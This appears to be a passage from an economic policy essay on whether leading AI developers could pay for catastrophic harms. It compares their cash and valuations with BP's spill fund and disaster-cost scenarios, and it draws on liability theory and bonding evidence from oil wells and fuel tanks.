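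Anthropic would also have to pay mostly with investors' money, because its business does not yet earn enough. Rijo reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, less than BP's fund, and an operating loss of $567 million. The loss came partly from renting $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than the company's long-term contracts. A $20 billion bond is therefore small compared with Anthropic's valuation, and the company could pay it from its cash, but it is more than the company's revenue for the quarter.

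Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* puts Anthropic's commitments to its infrastructure suppliers at nearly $901 billion, 45 times BP's fund. This is some evidence that investors will tolerate very large obligations. But they expect the computers to earn revenue, while a bond to compensate victims would earn at most the interest on its assets.

### A bond in proportion to BP's

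BP's $20 billion was 10.6 percent of its value before the accident. A government that demanded the same share from AI companies would ask for much more than $20 billion:

| Company | Bond at 10.6% of value | Cash | Would the cash cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing shares | $116 billion | $240 billion | Yes, twice over |
| Anthropic, wider count | $159 billion | $240 billion | Yes, 1.5 times over |
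| OpenAI | $132 billion | Not published | Probably not |
| Meta | $180 billion | $82 billion | 46% of it |
| SpaceX | $185 billion | $75 billion raised in its listing | Probably not |
| Microsoft | $381 billion | $90 billion | 24% of it |
| Alphabet | $402 billion | $127 billion | 32% of it |

Anthropic is the only one of these companies that clearly holds enough cash to cover its bond, because it has just sold so many shares. OpenAI raised $133 billion in 2026, almost exactly the size of its bond, but part of that money was conditional, and the company has been spending heavily.

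The table makes Alphabet and Microsoft look weaker than they are. BP had three and a half years to produce its $20 billion, and it used income and asset sales. On the same schedule, Alphabet would owe about $115 billion a year. Its operations brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $168 billion a year at that rate, so it could pay if it cut its capital spending sharply. Microsoft would owe $109 billion a year, about 60 percent of what its operations brought in during its latest financial year.

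A regulator could reasonably scale BP's fund by income instead of share price. In the second quarter of 2010, BP's operations generated $8.9 billion in cash before spill costs, and its fund was worth about 2.25 times that amount. The same multiple of quarterly operating cash gives a bond of $94 billion for Alphabet and $103 billion for Microsoft. For Anthropic, using its cash flow in the first half of 2026, it gives only $4.4 billion.

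Anthropic's bond would be $4.4 billion based on cash flow, or more than $116 billion based on the company's value. The share price reflects profits that investors expect years from now, while cash flow reflects what customers pay today. BP was a mature company, so its two measures were much closer. The value-based figure is a fair estimate of what Anthropic could raise from investors before a disaster. The income-based figure is closer to what it could pay from its business afterward, if the business survived.

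### How large could the harm be?

Neither method accounts for the harm an AI system might do. No one has a reliable estimate of the cost of an AI catastrophe, but lawmakers, insurers and economists have put figures on comparable events.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a property-damage threshold of $1 billion. This is the minimum damage the laws are meant to address, not a forecast. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about ten times as much.

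*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, models an attack on the American power grid. In the scenario, attackers plant malicious software in power-station control rooms and damage 50 generators. Across 15 states and Washington, D.C., 93 million people lose electricity, some for a day or less and others for weeks. The report estimates that this would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In the $243 billion version, insurers would pay $21.4 billion, less than a tenth of the loss.

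In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major financial payments system disrupts businesses around the world. It estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion of economic output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The $3.5 trillion is an average across three levels of severity, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

*The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, published in October 2020 by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, put the pandemic's cost to the United States at about **$16 trillion**. That included $7.6 trillion of lost output, $4.4 trillion for early deaths, $2.6 trillion for lasting damage to survivors' health and $1.6 trillion for mental illness. The estimate for early deaths was too low, because it assumed 625,000 deaths, at $7 million each, and more than 1.1 million Americans eventually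 died. But the economy recovered faster than forecasters expected. The International Monetary Fund later put lost output worldwide at $13.8 trillion through 2024, without counting deaths or illness. Pandemics are a relevant comparison because AI developers already test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

The next table compares losses with each company's cash and valuation. "Cash" means the company's cash would cover the loss. "Value" means the loss is larger than its cash but smaller than its valuation. "Neither" means the loss exceeds both.

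| Loss | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX | Meta | Microsoft | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (state laws) | Cash | Cash | Cash | Cash | Cash | Cash |
| $10 billion (NotPetya) | Cash | Cash, probably | Cash, probably | Cash | Cash | Cash |
| $65 billion (BP's final cost) | Cash | Unclear | Unclear | Cash | Cash | Cash |
| $243 billion (power grid) | Value | Value | Value | Value | Value | Value |
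| $1 trillion (power grid, extreme) | Value | Value | Value | Value | Value | Value |
| $3.5 trillion (payments system) | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Value | Value |
| $16 trillion (pandemic) | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

A loss of $82 billion would exhaust Meta's cash and a loss of $240 billion would exhaust Anthropic's, the smallest and largest of the known balances. Exhausting a company's entire valuation would take a loss of between $1.1 trillion and $3.8 trillion. Together, the six companies were worth about $13 trillion, less than the pandemic cost the United States. That total counts some value twice, because Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

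A company's value overstates what victims could collect, because the share price would fall after a disaster and suppliers would have claims too. Suppose Anthropic caused the $243 billion grid failure, went bankrupt with its $240 billion intact and owed suppliers the full $441 billion on the contracts it cannot cancel. Each creditor would get 35 cents on the dollar, and the victims would share about $85 billion.

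Putting the money in trust beforehand would help a great deal in that case. If Anthropic had secured all its cash for victims and bought $20 billion of insurance, about the most Trout thinks one company could get, victims would have $260 billion, enough to cover the milder grid failure in full. The bonding gap would be $740 billion for a $1 trillion loss and $3.24 trillion for the attack on the payments system. A company could not lock up all its cash and keep operating, so the gap would be larger in practice.

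A court would not make a developer pay for every dollar of lost output. American courts usually refuse to compensate people who lost income but suffered no injury or property damage, and many people would struggle to prove that an AI system caused their loss. The money available would therefore fall short of the damages awarded by less than it falls short of the total harm. Victims would bear the losses that courts did not compensate.

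### Why no sum covers extinction

Multiplying the $7 million that Cutler and Summers assign to each life by the world's 8 billion people gives $56,000 trillion. That is more than 100 times the total wealth of the world's households, roughly $500 trillion. No company or government could secure $56,000 trillion.

The multiplication is also close to meaningless. Economists estimate the value of a life from the payment people accept for small risks of death, such as the extra pay for a dangerous job. Someone who wants $700 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept certain death for $7 million. The total also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

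No amount of money could compensate for human extinction, because no one would be left to receive it. A trust fund for human extinction could only pay beforehand, for work that makes extinction less likely.

### Do the results survive other assumptions?

The older sums should be adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices have risen by roughly half since 2010, doubled since 1996, when a court entered the judgment that Exxon appealed, and tripled since 1985, when Texaco faced a $13.3 billion bond. A stricter comparison would also halve OpenAI's valuation. A drop of that size is plausible, since Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 percent in about six weeks in the fall of 2026.

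| Sum | Original ratio to OpenAI's valuation | After inflation | After inflation, with the valuation halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon's security | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| BP's fund | 1.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Bond demanded of Texaco, never met | 1.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Price-Anderson total | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| EDF's fund | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| All American decommissioning trusts | 8.0% | 8.0% | 16.0% |

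(The last three sums date from 2024 to 2026, so inflation makes little difference to them.)

No sum that one company secured reaches 10 percent, even under the harsher assumptions. This is also true for Anthropic, where EDF's fund would equal 9.6 percent of the value of existing shares if that value were halved. The national total for the trusts does rise to a noticeable share under those assumptions, so the claim that past assurances are tiny holds for single companies but less well for whole industries.

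Inflation raises the cost of disasters too, so adjusting only the old bonds for it would make the available protection look better than it is. The $243 billion grid failure would cost about $340 billion in 2026 prices, well beyond Anthropic's cash.

Counting only posted money changes the comparison most. Exxon's security and nearly all of the Price-Anderson total drop out because they were promises, and BP's fund drops out because BP had put nothing into it when the well blew out. The decommissioning funds remain, but they pay for dismantling reactors. The largest remaining fund for accident victims is California's Wildfire Fund, which held $14.4 billion in March 2026, or 1.2 percent of OpenAI's valuation. No AI developer is known to hold any money in trust for victims of AI disasters, so by this measure the bonding gap equals the whole loss, even for a $1 billion accident that any of the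 six companies could afford.

Anthropic could still post a bond as large relative to its valuation as BP's was if its share price fell, because it has already raised the cash and the bond would shrink with its valuation. But it could not do so if it had first spent most of that cash on computing.

The $16 trillion loss from the pandemic exceeds every company's valuation under every assumption. The loss from the attack on the payments system would also exceed every valuation if valuations halved, because Alphabet would then be worth $1.9 trillion and Microsoft $1.8 trillion. Whether a developer could cover a loss is least certain between about $240 billion and $1 trillion. A developer could perhaps cover a loss of that size by selling shares at November 2026 prices, but the disaster could easily halve those prices, which would leave OpenAI and Anthropic each worth less than $1 trillion. Money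 for losses in this range would therefore have to be in place before the accident.

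## Does the gap change how carefully a developer behaves?

In the standard economic model, a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. But the incentive to prevent harm depends on how much shareholders could lose, and shareholders in a leading AI developer could lose far more than victims could collect. A company worth $1.25 trillion may have good reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster even if it holds only a small fraction of $1 trillion in cash.

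### Shavell's model

Shavell's 1986 paper on the judgment-proof problem describes a company deciding how much care to take. In the simpler version that Shavell published in 2005, the company chooses its level of care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where x is also the cost of that care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The term min(y, h) is whichever of the two is smaller, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h. If the company's assets are smaller than the harm, it ignores the part it could never pay for, and it stops spending on care too soon.

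Suppose a $5 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would reduce the expected harm by $10 billion, so it is well worth buying. But a company that can lose only $200 billion would reduce its own expected loss by just $2 billion, so it would decline. A company with $1.25 trillion at stake would face the full $1 trillion loss, so it would buy the precaution, as would any company with more than $500 billion at stake.

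These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. If a court would accept the precaution as sufficient care, buying it removes the company's whole liability instead of halving the risk:

| What the company can lose | Value of the precaution to it, strict liability | Value of the precaution to it, negligence |
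|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

A negligence rule halves the break-even stake to $250 billion. This advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions a careful developer would take, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

A small stake also affects whether a company goes ahead with a risky project at all. Suppose the $1 trillion risk comes from releasing a model that would earn $6 billion. The company with $200 billion to lose would release the model without the precaution, because it would expect to pay only $4 billion. Even with the precaution, the release would cost society $15 billion, of which $5 billion is the precaution and $10 billion is expected harm.

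### What shareholders can lose and what victims can collect

Shareholders can lose no more than the company's valuation, which limits deterrence. Compensation has a lower limit because victims can collect only what the company can turn into cash.

If a $1 trillion judgment bankrupted Anthropic and nobody would buy the business, shareholders would lose the $1.1 trillion their shares were worth at the listing price, while victims and suppliers would share about $240 billion in cash. The remaining $860 billion of the company's value would disappear. If the business survived, victims might receive shares in it, as PG&E's victims did, and they could recover more.

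Victims often get much less than the ceiling. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), says there is often little money left by the time a bankruptcy gets to environmental costs. Legal fees reduce the amount further. Shavell cites a 2002 survey in which American victims received 42 percent of what defendants paid out.

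The two ceilings are close together for an ordinary company, whose value is mostly in assets that creditors can sell, so they are easy to confuse. They are far apart for AI developers because most of a developer's value comes from profits that investors expect later. A large bonding gap is therefore strong evidence that victims would go unpaid, but weaker evidence that the developer has no reason to be careful.

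### Is a high valuation a sufficient stake?

In the model, what its shareholders could lose is enough to make a developer worth over $1 trillion careful without a bond, but only about harms that are smaller than its valuation and that courts would make it pay for. For a larger harm, such as a $16 trillion disaster on the scale of the pandemic, cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent would be worth $160 billion to society but at most $12.5 billion to the shareholders of a $1.25 trillion company.

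Courts may also award much less than the harm. If a $1 trillion disaster led to only $400 billion in damages, the precaution would reduce the company's expected legal bill by $4 billion, so the company would not spend $5 billion on it, however high its valuation.

After a disaster, the developer's share price might collapse whatever the courts decided, because customers left or governments banned the model. Victims could then collect less, but the developer would not be less careful, because shareholders fear losing $600 billion to a ban as much as to a judgment. In the example with $400 billion of damages, a further $600 billion loss of business would make the precaution worth $10 billion again.

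The risk of an industry-wide collapse deters a developer less when a rival could also cause it. Suppose a $1.25 trillion developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that another company's accident will wipe out the whole industry's value. Its own precaution then helps only in the 40 percent of cases where that doesn't happen, so the precaution is worth $5 billion (1 percent of 40 percent of $1.25 trillion), which is exactly what it costs. If the developer expected its rivals to be any more careless, it would have no financial reason to pay for the precaution.

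High valuations can also disappear before any accident, and a company close to failure has an incentive to gamble. American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that taking large risks can be profitable for a company that can escape its largest debts through bankruptcy. For example, a struggling developer whose shares are worth $10 billion might rush out a model that is equally likely to raise their value to $50 billion or reduce it to nothing, and that has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The gamble raises the expected value of the shares to $25 billion, while the expected harm is $50 billion. Today's valuations give little protection against this, since the danger comes from whichever developer is falling behind its competitors at the time.

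Finally, the interests of the people who make the decisions can differ from those of the shareholders. An executive with 0.01 percent of a $1.25 trillion company owns shares worth $125 million. Buying the precaution makes the company $5 billion better off on average, but the executive only $500,000 better off. A $2 million bonus for releasing the model on time would outweigh that. Founders can also keep control of a company while owning only a small share of its value, as Anthropic's voting structure allows.

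Some decision-makers care about more than money, which can make them less or more careful than the model predicts. A founder who badly wants to be first may accept risks that shareholders would reject, while one who is afraid of causing a catastrophe may spend more on safety. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, though he notes that imprisonment is costly to society.

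### What does a bond add?

A bond that a company funds from its own assets secures money for victims and puts them ahead of other creditors, but it doesn't raise the most the company can lose. If the developer with $200 billion moves $50 billion into a trust, it still has $200 billion at stake, and the precaution is still worth $2 billion to it.

The trust can make the company more careful in two less direct ways. First, it stops the company from spending the $50 billion or paying it out to shareholders before an accident, which matters because, as Shavell points out, companies can shield assets from liability. Second, if the company sells new shares to fill the trust, its total stake rises to $250 billion and the precaution becomes worth $2.5 billion.

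A regulator could also bar companies with too few assets. Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is below the full harm, because a higher one shuts out companies whose work is worth the risk. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million of assets would exclude owners who would be willing to pay the $100,000. Requiring an AI developer to have assets equal to a multi-trillion-dollar harm would probably exclude every developer.

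An insurer adds its own money and has a reason to monitor the company. If the developer with $200 billion could buy another $400 billion of cover at a premium equal to the expected payout, it would pay $8 billion without the precaution. The premium would fall to $4 billion if the insurer could check that the company had taken the precaution. That saving and the lower risk to the company's own assets would together make the precaution worth about $5.9 billion, enough to justify buying it.

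If the insurer could not check, the company would pay $8 billion whether or not it took the precaution. It would then have only $192 billion left to lose, so the precaution would be worth slightly less to it than without insurance. Shavell concludes that in that case, requiring a company to have its own assets may work better than requiring insurance.

No insurer sells $400 billion of cover. With $20 billion of cover, Trout's upper limit, the precaution would be worth about $2.2 billion to the developer, which would still decline to take it. The insurer would have little reason to insist, because the precaution would reduce its expected payout by only $200 million. Insurance on this scale could pay for inspections and cheap safeguards, but not for expensive ones. Trout's proposed government fee for larger losses could provide the incentive that insurance doesn't.

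A surety's promise has a weaker effect because the surety can try to recover its money from the company afterward. Sureties improve safety mainly by refusing to back companies they distrust. Where neither kind of guarantee is large enough, a regulator could instead base the size of a bond on what a developer would gain from breaking a particular safety promise, which may be far less than the harm from breaking it.

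Making other companies liable also puts more money at stake. Shavell discusses extending liability to parent companies and others connected to the company that caused the harm. This works best when they have money of their own and can control what that company does. If courts could hold a large investor such as Google liable for an Anthropic accident, Google would have a strong reason to ask about safety, and it might decide not to invest.

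### Texas oil wells

Oil drilling offers some of the best evidence on what happens when a government starts requiring bonds. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a June 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas companies to obtain bonds. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare companies that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them.

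The requirement pushed weak companies out of the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that the share of companies leaving that year rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10 percent. Among companies that had been producing since before 1997, 28 percent of the smallest fifth left, up from 17 percent a year earlier. In the largest fifth, about 7 percent left in both years. Once the smallest 80 percent of companies had bonds, their oil and gas output fell by about 5 percent.

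Environmental damage fell too:

- Companies leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month, and this fell to about 3. Per site, the number fell by 65 percent.
- Violations of rules that protect water fell by about 23 percent.
- Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimate to 51 percent.

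The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on companies leaving. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies, so he compared statewide blowouts before and after the law. Something else might have changed at the same time. He checked the other Texas oil and gas rules introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found most were procedural.

Violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones, according to the American Economic Association. This fits Shavell's model, since the small drillers had the least to lose. Some of the improvement came from drillers taking more care, and some from the worst drillers leaving and larger companies with better records taking over their production.

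The bonds achieved this even though they were small. A Texas company with 100 or more wells needs a bond of only $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, while plugging a well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. The bonds probably worked because drillers had to persuade an outside company to back them, at a price that depended on the drillers' finances and safety records. A small bond can therefore improve safety while leaving most of the clean-up unfunded. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) reports that between July 2017 and April 2019 the government identified 89 more wells on federal land that it would have to clean up because the bonds were too small.

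An AI developer is like the larger Texas drillers in size but like the small ones in its ability to pay for a disaster, so it is hard to say which it most resembles. Even the largest fifth included drillers with little more than $1 million of annual revenue, far less than any leading developer has. Those larger drillers could probably pay for most of the damage they might do, but a developer worth $1 trillion could not cover a multi-trillion-dollar disaster.

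### Underground fuel tanks

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, tested whether the way companies pay for assurance affects how careful they are. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund that charged every owner the same small fee, typically $100 a tank, and drew most of its money from a gasoline tax. Michigan's fund ran out of money and closed, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. The other two states kept their funds.

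Private insurers charged careful owners much less. In one insurer's 2004 price list, a year's cover cost $185 for the safest new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, the savings from a double wall were worth more than $5,300, while a double-walled tank cost about $3,000 extra.

Leaks fell in all three states as newer tanks replaced old ones, but they fell most in Michigan:

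| State | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–1994 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell by 1.53 more per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. That amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

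Sites closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so closures do not explain the difference. Among sites that stayed open, Michigan's leak rate fell by about twice as much as Illinois's, probably because Michigan's owners had replaced their tanks or maintained them better. However, Michigan started with more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve, and three states are a small sample.

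Every owner in the study had some form of assurance, so the study cannot show whether assurance is better than none. Its results do support charging according to risk, but that was easier for tanks than it would be for AI, because insurers could see a tank's age and materials and had thousands of leaks to learn from.

Insurance may have advantages over other policies when companies are small. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small companies that own tanks can escape fines by going bankrupt and may ignore safety rules. An insurer collects its premium before any leak, when the owner can still pay.

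### Passing the risk to a weaker company

A company can also avoid liability by selling the risky asset. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of transfers of American oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value companies. After the transfer, these wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them.

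Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small company with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. But NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* explains that a strong company can also sell to a weak one that will go bankrupt or walk away instead of paying to plug the well. It puts the usual cost of plugging at $20,000 to $180,000 a well. The University of Michigan's Ford School, where Hausman works, notes that states often require too little financial assurance to make companies plug their wells.

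An AI developer could do something similar by moving a risky model into a subsidiary or licensing it to a startup with few assets. A rule based only on the developer's own balance sheet would not cover this. Requiring assurance for each high-risk model, whoever operates it, would make the transfer less useful, because the new operator would have to provide the same security.
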